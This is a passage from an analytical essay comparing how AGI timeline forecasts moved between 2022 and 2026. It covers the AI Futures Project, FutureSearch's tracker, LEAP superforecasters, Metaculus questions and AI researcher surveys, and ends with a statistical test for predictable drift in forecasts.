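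Most of the fifteen moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, though Tamay Besiroglu did not. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved to an earlier date, while Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community moved to later ones. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026, including the tracker's author, moved earlier. FutureSearch connects these changes in direction to which companies were leading at the time, first OpenAI with ChatGPT, then xAI, Meta and Google, then Anthropic.

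In 2025, Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research organisation Rethink Priorities whom FutureSearch calls an elite forecaster, also moved his AGI date later. FutureSearch's commentary doesn't give his reasons. Because he wasn't on the *AI 2027* team, his revision suggests that the shift to later dates that year was more than a correction to that team's models.

The pattern is weaker evidence than fifteen independent forecasts would be. Five of the entries are FutureSearch itself and people who worked on *AI 2027* or its forecasts, and Kokotajlo drew on Greenblatt, who has his own entry. Many of the others watch the same METR chart. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind run companies that build AI, and nobody selected them for accuracy. The tracker also rounds the forecasts to four dates, so a revision from January 2026 can appear under late 2025.

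FutureSearch acknowledges that its definitions are loosely matched. This affects comparisons between people's dates more than the direction of each person's revisions. Two people whose medians are five years apart may simply be forecasting different things. A person who moved to an earlier date still revised their forecast if they kept the same definition, but Kokotajlo's record shows that people don't always do so.

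FutureSearch's author adds that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to move their date earlier next month should move it now. The author admits to having a feeling about the next direction anyway.

### A rebuilt model in the summer

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model substantially but its dates only slightly. The team had become uneasy about relying on time horizons alone, and added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the team prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

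A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in the spring of 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the full model's median, delays the milestone by less than four months. This low sensitivity to the threshold is an advantage over the time-horizon method, where forecasters disagree widely about what the threshold should be.

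Current uplift is harder to estimate. Surveyed Anthropic employees reported that it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its own figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The methods aren't fully independent, since the same people chose the parameters for each. The team says it tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but acknowledges it may have been subconsciously biased. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his own uplift figures.

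A reader of the AI Futures Project blog quoted Kokotajlo's new median for AGI as November 2028, some months earlier than his April median. The same reader noticed that the probability he gave to AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. The reader also noticed that his median for a superhuman AI researcher, which should come before AGI, was a month after his median for AGI.

### The METR report of November 2026

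Less than three months later, the forecasters moved their dates much earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

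They also gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was 23%. An increase from 23% to 35% raises the odds by a factor of 1.8. If the 65% is his, his odds rose about sixfold, a much larger revision than Samotsvety's after ChatGPT.

The new data that caused this revision also counted against the model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. In response, the team kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations of research skill, coding uplift and the share of Anthropic's work that AI had automated gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February 2027 date therefore came from a model that the data had just shown to be wrong in some way, and the team had possible explanations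 for the error but no firm conclusion.

Others thought the revision went too far or came too late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argued that many forecasters were making revisions they should have made months earlier, because the AI companies had been describing the pace of their work. On that view, a revision's date shows when a forecaster took the evidence seriously, which can be well after it became available.

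*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) largely endorses METR's findings but disputes the forecasts built on them. METR's report is evidence that AI is automating AI research. People who expect AGI much later often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, because that step may require data from fields where it is slow to collect. METR did not study that step. Tadepalli's objection therefore challenges the team's 35% to 65% forecast for AGI more than its date for a superhuman AI researcher, because the AGI forecast depends on a short gap between the two milestones.

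## Superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, summer 2025 to spring 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published many revisions, but they are two colleagues who share a model. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has about 60 superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute can ask them the same question more than once. Those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their estimate of how much AI will matter by 2040, which is good evidence that they changed their minds. In the spring, the panel's superforecasters also gave a date for AGI of 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 that the XPT's superforecasters gave in 2022. The 13-year difference partly reflects a real change, but it also reflects differences in what the institute asked and whom it asked.

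### The question asked twice

Each LEAP survey has five or six questions. Superforecasters earn about $83 per survey and experts about $167, and both can win prizes for accuracy and good explanations. In their LEAP white paper, Murphy and colleagues said they planned to repeat questions from the second year onwards. The first repeat came in the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

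It concerned AI's impact on society by 2040, measured on the Technological Richter Scale, which the election forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions from 1 to 10. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is at Level 8 (technology of the century), agriculture at Level 9 (millennium) and the rise of humans at Level 10 (epoch). Participants divided 100% among the levels, which gives each person an expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the averages for people who answered both times:

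| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.39 is equivalent to the average superforecaster moving 39 percentage points of probability up one level. The level that superforecasters most often chose as most likely also changed, from "technology of the decade" in the summer (38% of them) to "technology of the century" in the spring (43%).

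This comparison is cleaner than most AGI revisions allow, because the wording, the people and the deadline all stayed the same. A new definition or a change in the pool therefore can't explain the rise. Nor can the passing of time, because AI had nine months less to transform society by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated questions to a constant panel may help separate genuine updating from noise.

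Individual revisions were noisy. About 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one whole level and 11% lowered it by more than one, so the average rise is the net result of many large changes in both directions. The superforecasters may also have learned from the panel itself, since the institute publishes results and participants can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. By the spring the superforecasters had reached almost exactly the level at which the experts started, and the gap between the two groups had halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. This could be because some superforecasters deferred to the experts, or because the superforecasters simply realised they had been too sceptical.

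None of this gives a date for AGI, and 0.39 of a level can't be converted into years. AI could become as important as electricity without being able to do most jobs, and AGI could arrive in 2039 and have changed little by 2040. The panel distinguishes between what AI can do and what follows from it. In the tenth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a future in which AI progresses rapidly and, by 2030, matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that even then, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades.

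### Reasons for high and low forecasts

The institute's summary of the spring survey doesn't link the rise to any particular event. The written explanations from the first three surveys show what panelists disagreed about before the rise. One expert saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another thought progress over almost the same period had been immense.

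Several doubted that better AI would quickly change society. One argued that faster AI would make every slow step around it more expensive, just as a bottleneck in the Suez Canal would cost far more if world trade grew dramatically. Another wrote that major systems take longer than four or five years to change radically unless strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI won't exist by 2030. Some pointed to company leaders' track record on predictions, including Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars. However, an expert who favoured "technology of the century" argued that the investment and the competition for talent already guaranteed a technology of the decade, and that a technology of the millennium was possible if the pace continued.

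A good year for AI gives forecasters a reason to change their dates if they rely on the pace of progress since ChatGPT, but little reason if they rely on the shipping argument, because better models don't widen the canal. AI beat the panel's expectations between the two surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports, for example, that a new OpenAI model soon reached the score on a difficult programming benchmark that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030.

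Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours joined LEAP in August 2025 and made what he calls formal, "if rushed", forecasts. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes two mistakes that he had fixed by the end of 2025. He didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between that trend and the older one. He also underrated small gains at the bottom of a benchmark, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. His account concerns benchmarks, not the impact scale, but if other panelists made the same corrections, they would have had reason to expect more from AI by 2040.

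### The AGI question

In the same spring survey, panelists forecast whether most of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when. AGI meant a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by the standards of 2025) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such professionals perform.
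- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This is a demanding definition, because one stubborn occupation is enough to fail it. A laboratory's private system wouldn't count either. (A footnote in the institute's post describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher human standard but no limit on cost.)

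The median superforecaster and the median expert each gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. The median year, if agreement comes, was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

Both years assume that agreement comes before 2100, so the superforecasters' overall chance of agreement by 2047 is only about 40%. Multiplying each point of the experts' conditional forecast by 0.8 gives their overall chances, which pass 50% at about 2057:

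| Year | Chance of agreement by then, if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

If the superforecasters' answers were spread like the experts' but three years earlier, their overall median would be around 2054. That estimate is at least as rough as the experts' 2057.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

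The institute asks what the panel will think in the future because someone has to decide whether AGI exists before the forecasts can be scored. This method has already caused a problem with the first survey, in which participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The first version of the white paper, released on 10 November 2025, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

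But the institute had asked something else, namely what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose each scenario as the best match. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the discrepancy, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out why it matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and that 20% would choose it anyway if it weren't. The expected share of panelists choosing "rapid" is then

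0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

The institute scored answers by their squared error, so this expert's best answer is 36%. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, because that is the share the expert considers most likely. Both numbers differ from the expert's actual 23%. Readers can't convert the published average back into a belief about AI without knowing how much each person trusts the panel.

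Some participants probably didn't do this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted he had misread it. If many people gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, the original report was closer to what they meant than the corrected one, but nobody can tell how many did.

The Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording in three places in the white paper. The corrected text states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the project. Ezra Karger defended the method with the example of a stubborn man called Bob, who will call AI progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's own view is of little use, but his forecast of what the other experts will conclude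 can still be informative, and the institute can reward him if it proves accurate. Karger also thought the error didn't greatly affect the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that it didn't undermine the report as a whole, but would have preferred both a direct question about AI progress and some questions the institute can score.

The AGI question avoids the worst of this confusion because the institute asked for the probability of a single event, a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, instead of the share of people who will hold an opinion. AGI could still exist before the panel agrees that it does. Over 75 years a majority would probably notice, so the difference should mostly affect the date. Checking that an AI beats strong professionals in every desk job could take years, and in that case a forecaster who expects agreement in 2047 expects AGI itself somewhat sooner.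 It is not known how many participants allowed for such a delay. They also had to imagine the panel, or a successor, voting mid-century, although the institute has committed to at least three years of surveys and the experts in the first one were 37 on average.

The heading over the AGI results partly repeats the old mistake. It gives a median expert forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050" but omits the condition and the panel. The text below includes both, but a reader who quotes only the heading will be off by about seven years.

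Good Judgment has made a different complaint about the institute's summary of LEAP's fifth survey. The median superforecaster in that survey expected AI to beat the human baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. The institute's post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them expected an early win for reasons that had little to do with skill. The human baseline came from a single exercise in 2024, many questions concerned weather, sports or financial data, and new AI entries every two weeks made it likely that one would eventually succeed by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells human forecasts, but the caveats come from the institute's own full report.

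### From 2060 to 2047

The XPT's organisers asked for the year of "advanced AI" without telling participants to assume that it would arrive, and at least one forecaster answered "never". The fair comparison is therefore between the XPT's 2060 and LEAP's overall median of about 2054, a shift of about six years rather than 13.

The change in definition has the opposite effect. Beating strong professionals in every non-physical occupation is surely harder than passing the XPT's four tests, though the XPT's date also allowed for the chance that nobody would run them. If superforecasters now expect the harder milestone six years earlier than they used to expect the easier one, their forecast for any single milestone has probably moved earlier by more than six years.

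The experts' figures show how badly this comparison can mislead. The XPT's experts gave 2046 for advanced AI, while LEAP's experts gave 2050 with the condition and about 2057 without it. The later dates probably don't mean that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and reasoning models made AI experts more sceptical, because LEAP has a harder definition and different experts, and very few experts answered the 2022 question.

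Other questions from 2022 and 2023 make better comparisons, because they concern AGI itself. The LEAP column below assumes, as before, that the superforecasters' answers had the same shape as the experts' but came three years earlier, with straight lines between the known points:

| Earlier forecast by superforecasters | By | Earlier chance | LEAP, spring 2026 | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
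| Nick Bostrom affirms AGI (XPT, October 2022) | 2050 | 20.5% | about 44% | × 3.0 |
| AI does any human's job for $25 an hour (Good Judgment, spring 2023) | 2043 | 12% | about 33% | × 3.6 |
| The same | 2070 | 40% | about 64% | × 2.7 |
| Cheap AI replaces human labor, or an equal transformation (XPT's survey, winter 2022–23) | 2070 | 13% | about 64% | × 12 |

The first row is probably the best comparison of the four, because in both cases forecasters had to predict whether somebody else would agree that AGI exists, and neither question required AI to do physical work. Bostrom could apply whatever standard he liked, and his was probably no stricter than LEAP's. For 2100, forecasters gave 74.8% and 80% on the same two questions, which raises the odds by a factor of only 1.3, so most of the change concerns the next few decades.

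Part of the rise in those rows comes from LEAP excluding physical jobs, which the Good Judgment definition includes. The change in the last row is twelvefold mostly because the 13% was so low, even compared with Good Judgment's 40%.

A tripling of the odds by mid-century is therefore a reasonable estimate of how far superforecasters moved between late 2022 and spring 2026. It is only an estimate because nobody has matched the about 30 superforecasters who answered the XPT's question with the about 60 who joined LEAP. The repeated impact question supports the direction of the change over the last nine months of that period but can't confirm its size.

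The superforecasters' forecasts have also shifted relative to the experts'. In the XPT, they expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. In LEAP, they expected AGI, the ForecastBench milestone and AI that can handle day-long software tasks sooner than the experts did. But they still expected slightly less impact by 2040, and their date for when three companies with at most five employees each will first report valuations of $10 billion was a year later than the experts'. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 debate had similarly distinguished between AI's capabilities and its impact.

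### The surveys that followed

The panel's next two surveys didn't update the AGI date or repeat the impact question. The ninth, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and authoritarianism, and the tenth, from 16 June to 7 July, covered health, wealth and happiness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the ninth survey, the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Since LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system, such a restriction could delay AGI by that definition even if a system with the required capabilities already existed.

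The superforecasters' forecast of 2047 also came before METR's November report on faster progress at Anthropic. After that report, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues moved their dates much earlier.

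## Speed of revision compared with Metaculus and AI researchers

Between late 2022 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters roughly tripled the odds they gave to AGI by mid-century. The two comparison groups are much larger. Metaculus users can change their forecasts on any day, and published AI researchers answered large surveys in 2022 and 2023. Around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, median forecast years moved earlier by 7 to 48 years, depending on the group and the question. The odds changed much more uniformly, about doubling in nearly every case.

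### Two questions on Metaculus

A "Metaculus date for AGI" can come from either of two questions. The weaker is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which a user opened that January. The stricter, which opened in August, is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Each requires a single system to do four things:

| | Weaker question | Stricter question |
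|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad academic exam |
| Problem-solving | A 75th-percentile score on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 90% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt |
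| Action | All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions |

Neither question mentions jobs or the economy. In a comment on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), David Mathers described the criteria as technical benchmarks that matter little by themselves but that people presume will coincide with the transformative abilities they care about. 80,000 Hours considers the stricter question both too hard and too easy. The model car test could delay the date because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, but a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

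### How the Metaculus dates moved

These are readings of the stricter question's median:

| When | Median |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about 50 years away |
| End of October 2022 | 2040 |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2033 |
| Probably 2024 or early 2025 | April 2030 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |

The lowest value in any saved copy of the question is April 2030, but that copy is undated. At that point 1,499 people had forecast, and the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038. A Longterm Wiki summary gives a median around mid-2030 and mentions GPT-4o, so it dates from May 2024 or later. The low therefore most likely came in 2024 or early 2025. The readings for January 2025 and January 2026 come from 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, and the last reading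 comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

The Metaculus median fell by about 30 years before ChatGPT's release, from roughly 2070 to 2040, and by about ten years afterwards. Distant medians move easily, so the first shift doesn't necessarily reflect a change of opinion three times as large. The XPT's participants noticed part of this fall at the time, when one Metaculus date moved 15 years earlier within months.

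DeepMind's Gato, released in May 2022, probably contributed to the shift toward earlier dates on Metaculus, but it was one of several impressive systems that came out within a few months of each other. Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* tried to find the cause of the shift and couldn't. One of them saw an inverted V in the plotted forecasts, with dates drifting later throughout 2021 and then dropping steeply, and placed the turn around December 2021. This reader would have expected a turn in February or later, because Gato, the language models Chinchilla and PaLM, the image generator DALL-E 2 and the model Flamingo all appeared in those months. Another reader answered that the data were too noisy to pick out a month, since some forecasts from early 2022 gave later dates than some from late 2021.

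The median forecast for the weaker question moved even more. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, it went from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, Leong reported the median as a little over two years away, around mid-2025. It then moved to December 2026, then April 2027 and then October 2027 as more people forecast.

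This slippage is only weak evidence that AI disappointed people. When a commenter asked Leong why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI after GPT-4, Erich Grunewald replied that forecasters were predicting when the specific criteria would be met. As with the XPT's tests, the owner of a much better system might never run the tests those criteria require.

### Why the community figure reacts quickly

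Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. As a rule of thumb, it takes about √*n* new predictions to substantially change the community forecast on a question with *n* forecasters. The stricter question had about 1,800 forecasters in early 2026, so it would take about 42 new predictions.

If 42 of 1,800 forecasters moved from the later half to the earlier half, an unweighted median would shift only to what had been roughly the 48th percentile. When the median was July 2032, the quarter of forecasts just below it spanned about four and a half years, so at that spacing the shift would be about five months. With the extra weight on recent forecasts, the same people can move the date by years. In one week, when the question had 298 forecasters, fewer than 18 new predictions arrived and the median went from 2043 to 2039.

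The weighting is useful because a forecast that somebody made in 2021 and forgot about shouldn't count for much. But people are more likely to revisit an AGI question just after a release that impressed them, so the community figure may reflect their opinion before everyone else has reconsidered. It can also swing back when a few dozen other people update their forecasts.

The pool also grew from 298 forecasters to about 1,800, so most of those behind the 2026 figure didn't contribute to the earlier one. Newcomers with earlier dates could have caused some of the fall even if nobody changed their mind. 80,000 Hours thinks the forecasters are unusually interested in AI, so selection may skew the forecast at any one time as well. A comment under Leong's post gives a reason not to defer to them: a year before 13 AI questions resolved, the community's forecasts had scored slightly worse than answering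 50% every time.

### The surveys of AI researchers

The researcher surveys avoid the problem of people choosing when to answer. Grace and colleagues ran one from 12 June to 3 August 2022, after Gato and before ChatGPT, and another from 5 to 24 October 2023, seven months after GPT-4. The first had 738 respondents who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The second had 2,778 respondents from those two venues and four others. The two samples weren't matched, but respondents from the added venues gave similar answers to the rest, so the wider sample probably didn't cause the change in dates. The 2022 survey was a rerun of one from 2016 with almost identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

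For high-level machine intelligence, respondents had to judge when it would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the machines, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave these years for a 50% chance:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
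|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (high-level machine intelligence) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved by one year over six years that included GPT-3's release, then by 13 years in about 15 months. The 13-year change and the 48-year change for occupations were both statistically significant among respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years.

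The year with a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved much less, from 2029 to 2027. Both surveys also included the same 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. The average date for these tasks moved only one year earlier, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Since the researchers expected most such tasks within a decade, a one-year change is a more substantial revision for them than for a milestone in the 2060s.

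The AI researchers' revisions look less dramatic in odds than in years. The 2022 survey gave a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060, which implies 33% to 36% by 2047, depending on how one joins those points. The 2023 survey gave 50% by 2047, so the odds rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0. For occupations, the 50% date moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Assuming a constant yearly chance from 2022, the old forecast gave about 37% by 2116, so the odds rose by a factor of 1.7, which is, if anything, the smaller change of opinion.

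Todd cites a December 2024 result from a later survey in the series, in which over 1,000 published researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize kind. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. The mathematics forecast can't stand in for an AGI date, because a system might prove theorems long before it could do every human task. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is an opinion about policy and doesn't imply any particular date.

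### The winter of ChatGPT

The table below compares every group with usable figures from both before ChatGPT and between a few months and about a year after it. The last column uses a different target year for each group because few groups gave probabilities for the same year.

| Group | Forecasts compared | Median year | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | Sept 2022, Jan 2023 | 2060s, then 2041 | × 2.2 by 2042 |
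| Metaculus, stricter question | Oct 2022, Mar 2023 | 2040, then 2033 | × 2.2 by 2040 |
| Good Judgment, on Carlsmith's milestone | Sept 2022, spring 2023 | none given | × 1.9 by 2070 |
| Lifland alone | July 2022, Jan 2024 | 2050, then 2038 | × 2.1 by 2038 |
| AI researchers, every task | summer 2022, Oct 2023 | 2060, then 2047 | × 1.8 to 2.0 by 2047 |
| AI researchers, every occupation | summer 2022, Oct 2023 | 2164, then 2116 | × 1.7 by 2116 |

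Several entries in the table are estimates. Samotsvety gave no median year in September 2022, so "2060s" is interpolated from its probabilities for 2042 and 2100. Lifland's factor assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI. The Metaculus factor assumes that the distribution reached 75% about nine and a half years after its median, as it did when the Metaculus median was July 2032. On that assumption, the chance of AGI by mid-2040 rose from 50% to 69%. Assuming a constant yearly chance instead gives almost the same result.

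The revisions were strikingly similar, though some of that is probably luck. Samotsvety changed its definition, Good Judgment's forecasters debated the question and took on new members, and Metaculus had an open pool. Lifland was also one of Samotsvety's forecasters, so those rows overlap. Even so, there is no sign that people with elite forecasting records made much bigger or smaller revisions than AI researchers or a self-selected crowd. The groups disagreed about how far off AGI was, and most of that disagreement remained after the winter.

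Ranking the groups by speed is harder. Samotsvety's odds doubled within five months and the researchers' within about 15, but the 15 months is simply the gap between surveys. The researchers may have changed their minds within weeks of trying ChatGPT, but nobody surveyed them again until October 2023. Metaculus looks fast partly because it publishes its forecasts continuously.

Better evidence of a difference in speed comes from before ChatGPT. By October 2022, the Metaculus median had moved from about 2070 to 2040, while the researchers' median that summer was within a year of its 2016 value. Either the average NeurIPS author had not yet been persuaded by what changed Metaculus users' minds in early 2022, or that author had already taken it into account. The elite groups' speed over this period can't be compared, because Samotsvety published no AGI forecast before September 2022 and the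 XPT's superforecasters began forecasting only in June 2022.

The XPT's superforecasters are also missing from the table because a change in wording caused most of the difference between their two forecasts. Good Judgment has no AGI figure from before ChatGPT to compare with its 12% for 2043.

### From 2025 to 2026

Fewer groups can be compared after that, because Samotsvety had stopped publishing AGI dates and LEAP did not ask its superforecasters for one until spring 2026. For 2025, that leaves Metaculus and the two forecasters at the AI Futures Project.

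During 2025 the Metaculus median moved from July 2031 to November 2033. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, the passage of time alone would account for about a year of that shift. The chance of AGI by mid-2031 fell from 50% to roughly 37%, so the odds fell by a factor of about 1.7. Over nearly the same months, and assuming a constant yearly chance, Lifland's odds of AGI by January 2035 fell by a factor of 1.5. Kokotajlo's odds of AGI by the end of 2030 fell by a factor of 4.3, mostly because his starting date, 2027, was so early.

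The Metaculus and AI Futures Project forecasts changed direction together again in 2026. Metaculus moved 14 months earlier between late January and 15 March, and the AI Futures Project's AGI medians moved about a year and a half earlier between January and April. The comparison stops before METR's November report, so we can't use it to tell whether the Metaculus community reacted as strongly as Lifland and Kokotajlo did.

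From October 2022 to the spring of 2026, superforecasters' odds of AGI by 2050 rose by a factor of about 3.0, if the XPT's question about Nick Bostrom and LEAP's question about its own panel are close enough to compare. Metaculus's odds of AGI by 2040 rose by a factor of 2.4, on the same assumption about its tail as before. Both numbers are rough, so superforecasters may have moved as much as Metaculus forecasters did. Their dates are still much later, with an overall median around 2054, compared with 2032 for Metaculus.

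### Testing for predictable drift

Forecasters who keep revising in the same direction might have been able to revise sooner. A rational forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Large revisions are consistent with this, as long as the forecaster couldn't have predicted their direction.

The test uses the probability of AGI by a fixed date, because median years move later by themselves as time passes. Even this probability should fall slightly in any period when AGI doesn't arrive. If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 4% chance of arriving in the next year, there is a 4% chance that the 2040 forecast will rise to 100%. To keep the average at 50%, it must fall to about 48% in the other 96% of cases. From 2022 to 2024, forecasts instead moved towards earlier dates.

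In spring 2023, a LessWrong reader extrapolated the drift in the stricter question's forecasts. A straight line through the question's full history showed the AGI date falling by 5.5 years per calendar year. At that rate, it would have matched the current date on 9 October 2025. A line through the forecasts from 2022 onwards fell by 16 years per year and reached that point on 31 October 2023. The extrapolation got the direction of the next known medians right, since they were earlier, but it was badly wrong about the size of the change, and in 2025 the dates moved later.

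In the same discussion, another reader objected to the advice to "update all the way" at once, which implies that anyone who had followed GPT-3 should already have expected GPT-4. Most people couldn't try the models until their public release, and before then the claims about them sounded much like those about IBM's Watson, which had disappointed. For those people the news was only months old, and several revisions in one direction may have been reactions to several pieces of news.

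A test devised by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin makes it possible to be more precise. They compare how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty the movement removes. If *p* is the probability, movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a rational forecaster, the two amounts are equal on average:

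E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)]

This follows from the rule about tomorrow's average. If the expected value of p₁ is p₀, both sides reduce to E[p₁²] − p₀².

Suppose a forecaster at 50% is about to see evidence that will move the forecast to 70% or 30%, with equal chances. The movement is 0.2² = 0.04 either way. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.21, which is also 0.04. Two other forecasters who start at 50% behave differently:

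- The first goes to 80%, back to 50%, and to 80% again. Movement is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09. This looks like over-reaction, as most of the movement cancelled out.
- The second creeps from 50% to 70% in four steps of five points. Movement is 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01, and uncertainty has fallen by 0.04. This looks like under-reaction, since each step in the same direction could have been larger.

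A single forecaster can produce either pattern by chance, so the test needs many forecasts to be reliable. Applied to the dated readings of the stricter Metaculus question, with the same assumption about the tail, it gives:

| Reading | Chance of AGI by mid-2040 | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 50% | |
| March 2023 | 69% | 0.036 |
| January 2025 | 74% | 0.003 |
| January 2026 | 67% | 0.005 |
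| March 2026 | 71% | 0.002 |

Total movement is about 0.045, close to the 0.044 fall in uncertainty (from 0.25 to 0.206), so on these figures the community's forecasts were neither too volatile nor too slow to change. Including the undated low would raise movement only to around 0.05. Daily figures might show more excess movement, because when a few dozen recent forecasters shift the community forecast and others reverse it, the swing adds to movement without reducing uncertainty. The starting point also excludes the steep fall of early 2022.

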